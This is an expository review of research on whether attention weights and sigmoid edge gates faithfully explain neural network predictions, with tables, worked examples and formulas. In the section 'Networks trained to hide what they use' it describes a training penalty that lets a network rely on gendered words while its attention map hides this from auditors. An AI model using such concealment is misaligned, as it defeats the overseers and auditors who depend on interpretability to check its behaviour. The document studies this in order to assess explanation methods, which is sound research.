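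The results depended heavily on the encoder. When a recurrent encoder fed attention over hundreds of words, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a very large share of the words before the decision changed, whichever order they followed. The decision changed sooner with a convolutional encoder and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention weights ranked the inputs about as well as gradients did, or better, though the product of the two often ranked them better still. These differences between encoders match the gap that Jain and Wallace found between their BiLSTM and their averaging encoder, and the test behind them doesn't use gradients or leave-one-out as the standard.

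### What the existence of other weights implies

One of Wiegreffe and Pinter's two objections to the adversarial weights is logical. People use attention as *an* explanation, and the existence of another explanation doesn't make the given one false. The network computed one particular set of weights, even if many other sets would give the same output.

They also object that Jain and Wallace searched for weights one text at a time and never showed that a single trained network would produce them all. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) similarly argue in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* that nobody would rely on such weights as an explanation, because the model never outputs them.

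The logical objection depends on what an explanation is for. If an explanation only has to be a plausible rationale, the existence of other rationales is not a problem, and Wiegreffe and Pinter say the right test is to ask people. If it has to show how the model links its inputs to its output, they accept Jain and Wallace's demand that very different weights should not give the same prediction. They reject the way Jain and Wallace tested this, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

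### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter rebuilt Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM for six of the two-class tasks. In one test, they trained the same network with its attention weights frozen at equal values. In another, they trained eight copies of the ordinary network from different random starting points (seeds) and compared their attention weights. The other two tests used a simpler per-word network and a network trained to be an adversary.

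The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found. A perfect score is 1. The last four columns are for the per-word network, which processes each word independently of its neighbors and then adds up the results using the weights named in the column.

| Dataset | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, equal weights | Per-word, equal weights | Per-word, own weights | Per-word, BiLSTM's weights | Per-word, adversary's weights |
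|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – | – |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – | – |

On the two news datasets, learned attention improves the score by less than 0.01 over equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and drop both datasets, while keeping SST as a borderline case. One of the two is 20 Newsgroups, where Jain and Wallace found their lowest correlations. The general pattern remains without it, since their other correlations with a BiLSTM were also modest. Like any retrained ablation, the test measures a new network, so it doesn't settle whether the original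 one relied on its attention weights.

If retraining a network with a different random seed already changes its attention weights a lot, it is less remarkable that an adversarial search can find very different ones. On SST, the weights were surprisingly similar across seeds. They varied widely for patients without diabetes, the class for which Jain and Wallace's search found very different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as a reason to be less impressed by the search. The variation is also a problem for heatmaps, because two hospitals that trained the same network on the same records could get different maps for the same patient. Each map might still be faithful to its own network, but comparing seeds doesn't show whether it is.

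The per-word network tests whether the BiLSTM's weights carry information about the words themselves. On all four remaining datasets, the network did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, and worst with equal weights. The differences are tiny on SST but large on diabetes. This is good evidence that learned attention weights aren't arbitrary. It also limits the worry that a weight on a word is really a weight on its neighbors, because the per-word network benefited from the BiLSTM's weights without having access to the neighbors.

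The test is weaker evidence of faithfulness. The BiLSTM processes the whole text before it computes the weights, so the weights can pass information about context to a network that otherwise has none. According to Wiegreffe and Pinter, the test also measures a kind of importance that doesn't depend on the model. A faithful explanation has to describe a particular model, including its mistakes.

**A trained adversary.** To answer their own objection about separate searches, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete network to imitate the original's predictions with different attention weights. For each text, it minimizes

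$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b) = \sum_t \alpha_{a,t} \ln \frac{\alpha_{a,t}}{\alpha_{b,t}}$$

Here *a* is the adversary and *b* is the original network. TVD is the total variation distance between their outputs, and λ sets how strongly training rewards attention weights that differ from the original's. The adversary must use the same parameters for every text.

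The next table shows the results as λ rose. Each cell gives the F1 score, then the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original weights, which can't exceed 0.69.

| Dataset | λ = 0 | Best F1 with divergence above 0.4 | Largest divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.779, 0.10 | 0.775, 0.41 | 0.643–0.645, 0.69 |
| Anemia | 0.936, 0.06 | 0.942, 0.48 | 0.872, 0.69 |
| IMDB | 0.906, 0.04 | 0.906, 0.41 | 0.885–0.888, 0.69 |
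| SST | 0.816, 0.08 | 0.823, 0.51 | 0.811, 0.65 |

Networks trained only to copy the original model's predictions ended up with attention weights close to the original ones. When training also rewarded different weights, a single network could reach a divergence above 0.4 on every dataset without losing accuracy. So Jain and Wallace were right that very different weights can support the same predictions, and their result doesn't depend on solving a separate optimization problem for each text.

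Jain and Wallace did overstate how much attention weights can change without affecting the output. Their search reaches a given divergence with a much smaller change in output than the trained adversaries need. When the weights become almost completely different, the diabetes score falls to about 0.64, below the 0.706 that the network gets with equal weights. The diabetes data was the hardest case, as it was for Jain and Wallace, because even a modest change in the weights greatly reduces accuracy. On SST, the adversary can change its weights almost freely.

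Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave an adversary's weights to the per-word network. It performed worse with these than with equal weights on SST and IMDB, and did as well as with the ordinary network's weights only on anemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that adversarial weights aren't equally good explanations, because they lack something that the ordinary network learned about useful words.

The IMDB result also suggests that some accurate networks have misleading attention maps. The adversary scores 0.905, as good as the ordinary network, but its weights lower the per-word network's score to 0.700. Its attention map is therefore a bad guide to the useful words, and this can't be seen from its accuracy. Ordinary training doesn't seem to produce such extremely misleading maps on these datasets.

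The form of the reward helps explain why these weights are poor guides. For fixed original weights, the KL term is largest when the adversary puts all the weight on the word that originally had the least. Pruthi and colleagues trained a network with the same term on another task and found that, for most texts, the network put nearly all the weight on a single uninformative word.

The hidden state at that position may still be informative. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) measured how well attention weights correlate with the mutual information between each hidden state and the output, which is how much knowing one tells us about the other. The correlation was not much lower in adversarially trained BiLSTMs than in ordinary ones. One explanation is that the recurrent encoder moves useful information to the positions that will receive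 the most weight. The weights would then be a fairly good guide to which hidden states are informative, but a poor guide to which words are.

### Networks trained to hide what they use

Pruthi and colleagues asked a more practical question: could a company train a network that uses a person's gender and still show an auditor an attention map with no weight on gendered words? They chose a set of words for each task and added a penalty to the training objective:

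$$R = -\lambda \ln\Big(1 - \sum_{t \in I} \alpha_t\Big)$$

*I* is the set of positions of the chosen words. The penalty is zero when these words get no attention and grows without limit as their total weight approaches 1.

In one task, the network decides from a short biography whether a physician is a surgeon. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons from the data to encourage networks to use gender. In another task, the network identifies the gender of the pronouns in a biography, so it can't be fully accurate without them. For sentiment, they attached a random Wikipedia sentence to each movie review and penalized attention to the review, so the network could avoid the penalty only by attending to irrelevant words. They also used reference letters for graduate school, with the student's rank and percentile as the chosen words.

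The table compares ordinary training with training under the stronger of the two penalties (λ = 1). BERT is a transformer with 12 layers, each with 12 separate sets of attention weights, called heads. The BERT row gives the largest weight in any head.

| Task and network | Accuracy without the words (%) | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Ordinary weight on the words (%) | Accuracy with penalty (%) | Weight with penalty (%) |
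|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, BiLSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.7 | < 0.01 |
| Gender, BiLSTM | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | < 0.000001 |
| Gender, per-word network | 66.8 | 100 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 0.8 |
| Sentiment, BiLSTM | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 61.0 | 0.07 |
| Sentiment, BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 | 96.2 | 90.2 | < 0.001 |
| Letters, BiLSTM | 74.7 | 77.5 | 4.9 | 74.2 | < 0.01 |

The gender task is the clearest case. The penalized BiLSTM classified every biography correctly, which would have been impossible without the pronouns, yet gave them almost no weight. The method doesn't always work. On sentiment, the BiLSTM lost more than half of the accuracy it had gained from reading the reviews, and on the letters it did no better than a network that never saw the rank and percentile. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the smaller networks lack the capacity to do the sentiment task while hiding which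 inputs they use.

They then set the weights on the pronouns to exactly zero after training to find out how the networks were still using gender. The BiLSTM still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, because its recurrent connections had already copied the gender into neighboring hidden states. The per-word network can't do this, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. It had been relying entirely on words that received less than 1% of its attention, and it had learned much longer vectors for those words to make up for the small weights. A heatmap of the attention weights would not show the copied information or the longer vectors.

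Translation networks could also be trained to put little attention on words they use, but their translations got worse. Pruthi and colleagues penalized attention to the English words that correspond to each German word in the output. Attention to those words fell from 20.6% to 1.1%, and BLEU, a score for similarity to a human translation, fell from 24.4 to 20.6. With equal weights on all the words, the BLEU score was 18.5.

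In a small study of whether the altered maps would mislead people, three graduate students looked at predictions of the occupation networks and judged whether gender had influenced each one. They said yes for 66% of the predictions when shown ordinary attention maps and for none when shown the penalized network's maps, although that network also used gender. They also rated how well the maps captured the reasons for a prediction, giving the ordinary maps 3.00 out of 4, the penalized network's maps 2.67, and those of an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's 1.00. Three people are very few, but a larger group would probably have done no better, because nothing in the penalized network's maps showed that gender mattered.

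Akula and Zhu (2022) ran a much larger study, but despite its title, *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, it didn't test learned attention weights. It tested heatmaps from attribution methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME on VGG-16, an image classifier with no attention layer. Akula and Zhu split 180 people into nine groups and asked them to predict when the classifier would be right about photographs of birds. People who saw heatmaps did not do significantly better than people who saw no explanation. They rated the heatmaps' usefulness at only 1.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, while explanations based on concepts or contrasting cases got 6.1 to 7.4. The study is evidence that people get little from heatmaps of image regions, but a heatmap that doesn't help people may still be faithful.

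### Attention as attribution in language models

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers with one layer of attention. Today's language models are transformers, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and compute attention weights in many heads across many layers. A single heatmap therefore requires combining these weights. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), for example, measures the importance of each input token by averaging the weights over all the heads in the final layer. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that using attention takes little extra computation because the model has already produced the weights, but that raw attention isn't always faithful to the model's decisions.

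*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) studies how to use attention to measure influence more accurately. It defines a passage as influential if removing it would make the model's answer much less likely. Measuring this directly requires a separate run of the model for each removal. Averaged attention weights can be used instead and take less computation, but earlier work found them accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others.

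The reason, in their view, is that heads do different jobs. In one example, a model is asked about the lengths of a player's field goals in a football game, and one head in layer 19 puts high weights on the three correct distances in the game report. Heads in layers 6 and 25 put high weights on seemingly unrelated parts of the report. Averaging the weights mixes useful heads with useless ones. Suppose one head gives sentence X a weight of 0.8 and sentence Y 0.2, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The average favors Y, even if only the first head is relevant to the answer.

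Their method, AT2, therefore learns how far to trust each head. The score of a passage *s* is

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h} \, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the total weight that head *h* of layer *ℓ* gives to the tokens of *s*, averaged over the tokens of the answer. To find the coefficients θ, Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove random sets of passages from a collection of training examples and fit θ to predict how the probability of the answer changes. After that, scoring a new answer takes no further removals.

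Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores in two ways. They removed the *k* passages with the highest scores and recorded how far the log-probability of the answer dropped. They also made many random removals, predicted the effect of each by adding up scores, and checked whether the predictions ranked the removals in the same order as the real effects. AT2 performed about as well as methods that need many removals for every new answer, and it took several times less computation. It worked even where averaged attention was quite inaccurate. When they used the scores to delete unimportant passages from the context of HotpotQA questions, the models' answers improved.

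The weights in a transformer carry information about what the model uses, but a heatmap alone isn't enough to extract it, because removal experiments are needed to learn which heads to trust. The method also assumes that the effects of removing passages add up, which isn't always true. If two passages each contain the answer, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both makes the answer much less likely. Adding together a fixed score for each passage can't predict both results.

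### Which claims about attention survive

In the networks these studies tested, a larger weight does not always mean a more important input. Serrano and Smith's results are the best evidence, because they show this even for hidden states, where attention weights are most likely to match importance. The results are still consistent with a weaker claim, that the input with the largest weight usually matters at least as much as one picked at random. Attention weights are a better guide to importance when no encoder mixes the words first.

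A small attention weight on a word doesn't show that the network ignores the word. Pruthi and colleagues trained networks with a penalty for attending to chosen words, and the networks gave those words little weight while still using them. Developers could hide a network's reliance on certain words this way, so attention maps can't prove that a network is fair. Ordinary training has no such penalty, so these experiments don't show how often a normal network's map hides something important. But recurrent encoders move information between positions even in ordinary training, so a word with a small weight can still affect the output through other positions.

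Wiegreffe and Pinter refute the idea that learned weights are arbitrary, at least on their four datasets. They also show that the weights can change less freely than Jain and Wallace's adversarial search suggests. They do not show that the weights are faithful, and they say that anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model should hesitate. In a 2020 summary for AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language*, they warn against a single verdict for all cases and encourage researchers to test attention on their own task.

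That advice fits the evidence better than either title does. In 2019 work that Chaszczewicz cites, Vashishth and colleagues objected that the early studies had all tested a single type of language task, and they found that attention explained more on other types. For a new network, the most direct check is still to remove the highlighted inputs and see whether the prediction changes.

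## How the argument carries over to sigmoidal gates in message passing

Nearly all of the evidence so far concerns softmax attention over words. Many graph networks instead multiply their messages by sigmoid gates, and the people who build them often describe gates the way others described attention before 2019. Jain and Wallace's two expectations make sense for gates too. The gates should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. But the tests need some changes, because gates don't have to sum to one and a graph network applies them in every round of message passing.

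### Gated designs

Many later networks use a design that Bresson and Laurent (2017), in *Residual Gated Graph ConvNets*, built on an edge gate from Marcheggiani and Titov. One round is

$$h_v^{(k)} = h_v^{(k-1)} + f\Big( B_k h_v^{(k-1)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} g_{uv}^{(k)} \odot W_k h_u^{(k-1)} \Big), \qquad g_{uv}^{(k)} = \sigma\big( C_k h_v^{(k-1)} + D_k h_u^{(k-1)} \big)$$

Here *f* replaces negative values with zero, and the matrices are learned. The gate is a vector that has the same length as the message, and ⊙ multiplies the two component by component, so each component (or channel) of the message has its own gate. The network sums the gated messages instead of averaging them.

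Bresson and Laurent expect such gates to "learn what edges are important". To find communities in a graph, they want a network to use information from neighbors in the same community and ignore the others. They tested the design on random graphs with built-in communities, where they could have compared gate values on edges within communities to those on edges between them, but they measured accuracy and speed instead.

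Goel, Oleksiienko and colleagues (*Gated Graph Neural Networks for Learning Hidden Independent Cascade Dynamics*, 2026) use almost the same equations to estimate how readily each node of a network passes on an infection, given noisy symptoms. They write that the gates allow the model to "emphasize informative interaction pathways". On one simulated graph with noisy symptoms, 92% of their estimates were within 0.1 of the true probability, compared with 32% for a likelihood-based method. That method isn't the same network with its gates removed, so the comparison can't isolate what the gates add or show which messages they weaken.

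Other networks use a scalar gate, a single number that multiplies the whole message. Under the heading "Incorporating Edge Importance", *Dating Documents using Graph Convolution Networks* (2019) computes it as

$$g_{uv}^{(k)} = \sigma\big( w_{\ell}^{(k)} \cdot h_u^{(k)} + b_{\ell}^{(k)} \big)$$

where *ℓ* is the type of the edge. This gate depends only on the sender and the edge type. If a node sends messages along two edges of the same type, both get the same gate, even if the message matters to only one of the receivers.

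In *A graph neural network for deep learning-based full event interpretation at FCC-ee*, Graverini, Morand and colleagues (2026) also use scalar edge gates. Their network connects every pair of charged particles in a simulated collision and works out which particles came from the same decay. They say the gates "reduce the influence of less informative relations". They also train the gates on labels that mark pairs from the same decay, so even if the gates matched the decays, that wouldn't show that gates trained for accuracy alone find the right edges. Their results measure how well the network reconstructs decays, but not how the gates affect the reconstruction.

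A gate can also depend on features of the edge itself. *ProDyn0* (2019), which predicts how a protein domain behaves when stretched, adds a term for edge features inside the sigmoid of the per-channel gate. Marey and Laclau (2026), in *Edge-Girth as a Structural Edge Feature for Graph Neural Networks*, compute the gate from a vector for the edge. This vector initially contains the length of the shortest cycle through the edge, the number of such cycles, and any features from the dataset, such as bond type. In their network, this information can reach the nodes only through the gates. With counts of cycles of up to four edges in place of this cycle information, the network predicted a molecular property no better than it did with no cycle information. This is good evidence that gates can carry useful information about edges, but it doesn't show that the edges with the largest gates matter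 most.

Some gates don't distinguish between neighbors. *SiGMA* (Pellegrin, Fesser and Weber, 2026) applies a sigmoid gate to the combined output of each message-passing or attention head, with a separate value for each node. A gate of 0.2 multiplies everything the head collects for a node by 0.2, so it can't rank the node's neighbors.

### Agreement with other measures

With scalar gates, an experimenter can rank the edges by gate value and compare that ranking with the effect of removing each edge. With vector gates, the experimenter first has to reduce each vector to a single number. The 4-layer version of *ProDyn0* for classification has 50 channels, so each direction of each edge has 200 gate values, which a heatmap would have to combine into one color.

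Different methods can produce different rankings. Suppose a node has four incoming edges with two channels each, and the prediction is the sum of all eight products of gate and message.

| Edge | Gates | Message | Mean gate | Largest gate | Change when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 1, 2 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.6, 0.6 | 1, −1 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3, 0.8 | 2, 1 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
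| 4 | 0.2, 0.2 | 3, 2 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Ranking the edges by their mean gate across channels gives the order 2, 3, 1, 4, while ranking them by their largest gate gives 1, 3, 2, 4. Kendall's τ between these two rankings is 0, although both come from the same gates. Removing the edges one at a time gives the order 3, 1, 4, 2, which has a τ of 0 with the mean-gate ranking and 1/3 with the largest-gate ranking. An experimenter who reports only one of these comparisons is partly testing how the channels were combined, so a fair test should fix the method of combining them in advance or report results for several methods.

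Edge 2 has the highest mean gate, but removing it doesn't change the prediction because its two channels cancel out. Multiplying each gate by its message and adding up the channels would give the right ranking here, but that score uses the messages and the final layer as well as the gates.

### Shuffling the gates

Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights within each text, which kept their sum at one. There are two natural ways to shuffle the gates in a graph, and they test different things. Suppose edges 1 and 2 lead into node *v* with gates of 0.9 and 0.8, and edges 3 and 4 lead into node *w* with gates of 0.2 and 0.1. If every message is 1, *v* receives 1.7 in total and *w* receives 0.3.

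Shuffling the gates within each neighborhood leaves both totals the same, and because the messages are identical, nothing in the network changes. Shuffling all four gates across the graph gives *v* a total of 0.3, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.7, and only one in six of these shuffles keeps it at 1.7. A large effect from shuffling across the graph may therefore mean only that the amount of signal each node receives matters. Testing whether it matters which neighbor gets which gate requires shuffling within neighborhoods. That test is weak on molecules, because an atom with one neighbor has only one incoming gate, and an atom with two neighbors allows only one other arrangement.

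Graph networks also pose a difficulty that hardly arose with text. Jain and Wallace could replace the attention weights and keep the hidden states, because attention came after the encoder. In a graph network, changing the gates in round 1 changes the node states that the network uses to compute the gates in round 2. The experimenter can freeze the later gates at their original values, which tests the gates shown in the heatmap, or let the network recompute them. If the network recomputes them, a small change in the prediction could mean either that the shuffled gates didn't matter or that later gates compensated for the shuffling.

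Training methods can also make the shuffling result harder to interpret. For classification, *ProDyn0* uses dropout on the edge gates at a rate of 0.4, which sets a random 40% of the values to zero at each training step. A network trained this way learns not to depend on any single gate, so it should tolerate some shuffling even if it normally relies on its gates.

### Searching for adversarial gates

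For attention, the search covers only sets of weights that sum to one. For gates, each value can be anywhere between 0 and 1 regardless of the others, so the search covers a box:

$$\max_{g' \in (0,1)^{E}} \; \frac{1}{E} \sum_{e=1}^{E} |g'_e - g_e| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}[\hat{y}(g'), \hat{y}(g)] \le \epsilon$$

*E* is the number of gates, and the mean absolute difference replaces the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is meant for numbers that sum to one. Rescaling the gates to sum to one would hide some changes. For example, gates of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 would look the same as gates half that size, although halving them halves every message.

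In this example, four edges carry messages of 1, 1, −1 and −1 into one node, and the prediction is their gated sum. All four sets of gates below give a prediction of 0.5.

| Set of gates | Edge 1 | Edge 2 | Edge 3 | Edge 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| All higher | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Different order | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Mostly closed | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

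Attention weights could not all rise together as the gates do in the second row. Raising every gate leaves the prediction unchanged here because the messages cancel out, and it could also do so if a later step removed differences in overall size. If all four messages were positive, raising every gate would raise the prediction.

The search for alternative gates also has more freedom than it would with attention weights. Fixing the prediction leaves three independent directions for four scalar gates, but only two for four attention weights, which must sum to one. With 50 channels, the same four edges have 200 gates and 199 independent directions. Very different gates that give the same prediction should therefore be easy to find, so finding them would be weaker evidence against the gates as an explanation.

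Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies to gates. A network computes all the gates in a round with the same learned matrices, so a search on one graph may find gates that no trained network would produce. In the design from *Dating Documents using Graph Convolution Networks*, for instance, edges of the same type from the same sender must have equal gates, so a search that varied them separately would test gates the network could not produce. A better test would train a second gated network to match the original's predictions with different gates, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did for attention.

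### Where the argument becomes stronger

Jain and Wallace blamed the recurrent encoder for mixing words together before attention was applied. Message passing mixes information between nodes by design. In round 1, a gate on the edge from *u* to *v* scales a message about *u* alone, but in round 2, *u*'s state already includes information from its neighbors, possibly including *v*.

To see the effect on gradients, let each node's state be a single number and let each round simply add the gated messages to the old state. If we hold the gates fixed, the derivative of *v*'s state after two rounds with respect to *u*'s input is

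$$g_{uv}^{(1)} + g_{uv}^{(2)} + \sum_{w} g_{wv}^{(2)} \, g_{uw}^{(1)}$$

The last term covers every path from *u* to *v* through another node *w*, and it doesn't contain the gates on the direct edge. More rounds add more such paths, so the direct gate can become a poor guide to how much *u* matters. The first round is an exception, and the argument is weaker there than for a recurrent encoder, which can mix information from a whole text before the attention step.

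The gates themselves also depend on the surrounding context. Marey and Laclau update each edge's vector using the states of the two nodes it connects, and they point out that after *ℓ* layers a gate depends on the cycle information of every edge within *ℓ* steps. A high gate in a deep layer may therefore reflect something several edges away.

Unlike attention weights, gates also don't have to sum to 1, so a network can set every gate to 0.9. Using a sigmoid doesn't by itself make the network close the gates on useless edges. If useless messages are small, or cancel out later, closing their gates may not improve accuracy.

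This doesn't apply to every network with sigmoid gates. *Preference-Based Gradient Estimation for ML-Guided Approximate Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) adapts the residual gated design by dividing each gate by the sum of the gates on the node's incoming edges, separately in each channel. Gates of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 then become 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, so they do compete. *Gated Graph Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes its edge gates as scaling each edge by a value between 0 and 1, and implements them with graph attention networks that can use a sigmoid or another normalization. Interpreting a gate therefore requires checking its formula as well as its name.

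### A gate near zero

The argument is weaker for gates that are almost closed. In an average IMDB review of 179 words, uniform attention would give each word a weight of 0.0056, so a weight of 0.01 is above average. A gate of 0.01 removes 99% of its message, however many neighbors the node has. A small gate is therefore more informative than a small attention weight, at least about that message.

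A gate is less informative about the node that sent the message. Take four edges, *u*→*v*, *u*→*w*, *w*→*v* and *t*→*v*, with gates of 0.01, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 in both rounds. By the formula above, *u*'s influence on *v* is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74. Deleting the direct edge lowers it only to 0.72. A heatmap that shows *u*→*v* as unimportant would be accurate for that edge, but *v* still depends on *u*, mostly through *w*. A message with a large norm can also make up for a small gate, as it did in Pruthi and colleagues' per-word network.

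A gate of exactly 0 has the same effect as deleting the edge in some networks but not others. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, show that the two are equivalent if the network adds up its messages and the numbers multiplying them don't depend on which edges are present. The residual gated design meets these conditions because it computes each gate from the states of the two nodes the edge connects. A network that averages its messages doesn't meet them, because it divides by the number of edges. If three neighbors send messages of 1 with open gates and the fourth neighbor's gate is 0, the average is 0.75, but deleting the fourth edge raises it to 1.

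Li, Chen and Jin (2026), in *Explaining spatial information flow in short-term traffic forecasting models*, tested what happens when gates close during training. Their network forecasts traffic at 498 sensors on English trunk roads and has one graph attention layer in its encoder and one in its decoder. In each layer, a sigmoid gate ρ combines a sensor's own state $h$ with the combined state $\tilde{h}$ of its neighbors:

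$$\bar{h} = (1 - \rho)\, h + \rho\, \tilde{h}$$

They added a penalty on the gates to the training objective and increased its strength, λ. They also removed one or both graph layers and retrained the network. The error below is the mean absolute error in vehicles per hour for 30-minute intervals.

| Network | Mean encoder gate | Mean decoder gate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers, no penalty | 0.386 | 0.325 | 124.3 |
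| Both layers, λ = 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.089 | 118.1 |
| Both layers, λ = 1 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 118.3 |
| No encoder graph layer | – | – | 118.3 |
| No decoder graph layer | – | – | 117.8 |
| No graph layers | – | – | 127.8 |

Nearly closing the encoder gate gives about the same error as removing the encoder's graph layer. But the network with both gates nearly closed (λ = 1) is still 9.5 vehicles per hour more accurate than the one with no graph layers. A few sensors may have larger gates despite the small mean, or the network may have learned larger neighbor states that offset the small gates. Li and colleagues trained each network only once, but the gap is larger than the typical spread of about 4.2 among the last checkpoints of a single run.

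The table is also evidence against treating an open gate as a sign that its layer is necessary. Without the penalty, the decoder takes about a third of each sensor's new state from its neighbors, but the network performs better when retrained without that layer. Since removing both layers worsens performance, Li and colleagues conclude that the layers are largely redundant with each other.

They also found that sensors with more measured traffic had larger gates, with rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.86 across eight combinations of day and time. As they acknowledge, the network computes each gate from a state that already reflects recent traffic at the sensor, so the correlation could arise even if the forecasts didn't rely more on neighbors at busy places. These gates also control only how much a sensor takes from all its neighbors together, so the results don't show which neighbor matters.

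### Evidence from trained networks

No one appears to have published permutation tests or adversarial searches on sigmoid edge gates in trained message-passing networks. Extending Jain and Wallace's argument to these gates therefore relies on reasoning like that above and on evidence from related models.

The closest direct test is Resani and Shi's *Do-JEPA* (2026), which trains networks to predict what an action will change in a simulated world. They run the simulator twice from the same saved state, once with the action and once without, and the difference is the action's effect. One simulated world has four objects in a ring, each of which affects only the next, and three irrelevant variables. The network keeps a vector for each of the seven and passes messages between them, multiplying each message by an attention weight and a sigmoid gate. They don't rescale the gated weights afterwards,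 "so a closed gate blocks the message".

The paired runs also show how an effect spreads. If object *j* starts to respond one step after object *i*, Resani and Shi label the edge from *i* to *j* as having carried the effect. They compute the probability that a labeled edge has a higher gate value than an unlabeled one, which would be 0.5 for random gates. In networks trained without these labels, almost all the gates stayed open, and this probability was only 0.624. When training also pushed the gates to match the labels, the probability rose to 0.975. The mean gate value was then 0.95 on the four ring edges and at most 0.005 on the others, but the network became less accurate about the action's direct effect.

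This fits the point that gates don't have to close on useless edges. But the result isn't a general rule. Gates trained without labels scored 0.823, in a single training run, on a task where an agent pushes a block and objects are identified from video.

Prediction error was a poor measure of how well the gates worked. In a version of the pushing task that gives the network the objects' positions directly, the gated network predicted almost no effect on irrelevant variables and ungated networks predicted much larger effects, but their overall errors differed by at most 2%. When Resani and Shi trained gates in a ring world where effects could pass through several objects between observations, the gates' score for identifying direct connections fell from 0.999 to 0.337 out of 1, while prediction error hardly changed. The gates still indicated fairly well whether one object could affect another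 by any route. A high gate value between two objects may therefore reflect a chain of effects through other objects rather than a direct link.

These experiments compare gates with how effects travel in the simulated world. They don't test whether removing a message changes the network's prediction, so they don't measure faithfulness. A network with open gates everywhere might use all of its messages, in which case the gates would accurately reflect a network that had learned the wrong connections. Or the attention weights might suppress messages whose gates are open, in which case the gates alone would be misleading.

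Studies of related models give further reasons for caution. *GraphToolbox* (2026), a framework for testing forecasting networks, found that attention weights on one graph agreed only moderately with each neighbor's effect on the forecast. On another graph, each sending region had the same score for every receiver. *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG* (2026) found a negative correlation between gates and retrained ablation in a network that does not pass messages on a graph.

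Retraining can also overturn a convincing interpretation. *When Should Graph Attention Be Sparse?* (2026) presents a method that learns a number for each edge to control how sparse the attention is. In one training run on a standard graph, this number tended to be higher for edges into nodes with many connections (ρ = 0.27), which fitted the theory behind the method. Over ten runs with different random seeds, the correlation was weak and had the opposite sign, so the paper dropped the interpretation.

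## How a gate can set scale without showing importance

A gate affects a prediction only through the message it multiplies. If a message is 4 and its gate is 0.2, the network adds 0.8 to the sum, just as it does for a message of 1 with a gate of 0.8. A heatmap of the gates would show these two edges in very different colors.

### Opposite gates, same predictions

Many graphs have several types of edge, such as single and double bonds in a molecule, and a network can learn a separate message weight for each type. Suppose a node has one neighbor of type A and one of type B, with states $x_A$ and $x_B$. The network multiplies each state by the weight *w* and the gate *g* for its type, so the node receives

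$$g_A w_A x_A + g_B w_B x_B$$

Here are two networks that are identical except for these four numbers.

| | Gate A | Weight A | Product A | Gate B | Weight B | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Network 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |

Both networks add $0.8x_A + 0.8x_B$, so they make the same prediction for every graph. Yet the gates make edge B look four times as important as edge A in network 1, and the reverse in network 2. Removing either edge takes away the same term in both networks, so the occlusion effects are the same, as are the gradients with respect to the inputs. Any measure based only on how the output responds to the inputs must therefore rank the edges identically in the two networks. The gates rank them in opposite orders, so they can't match such a measure in both.

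The gradient with respect to a gate doesn't solve the problem. For edge A, it is $4x_A$ in network 1 and $x_A$ in network 2. Multiplying this gradient by the gate gives $0.8x_A$ in both. Serrano and Smith used the same product, with attention weights in place of gates, as one way to rank hidden states for removal.

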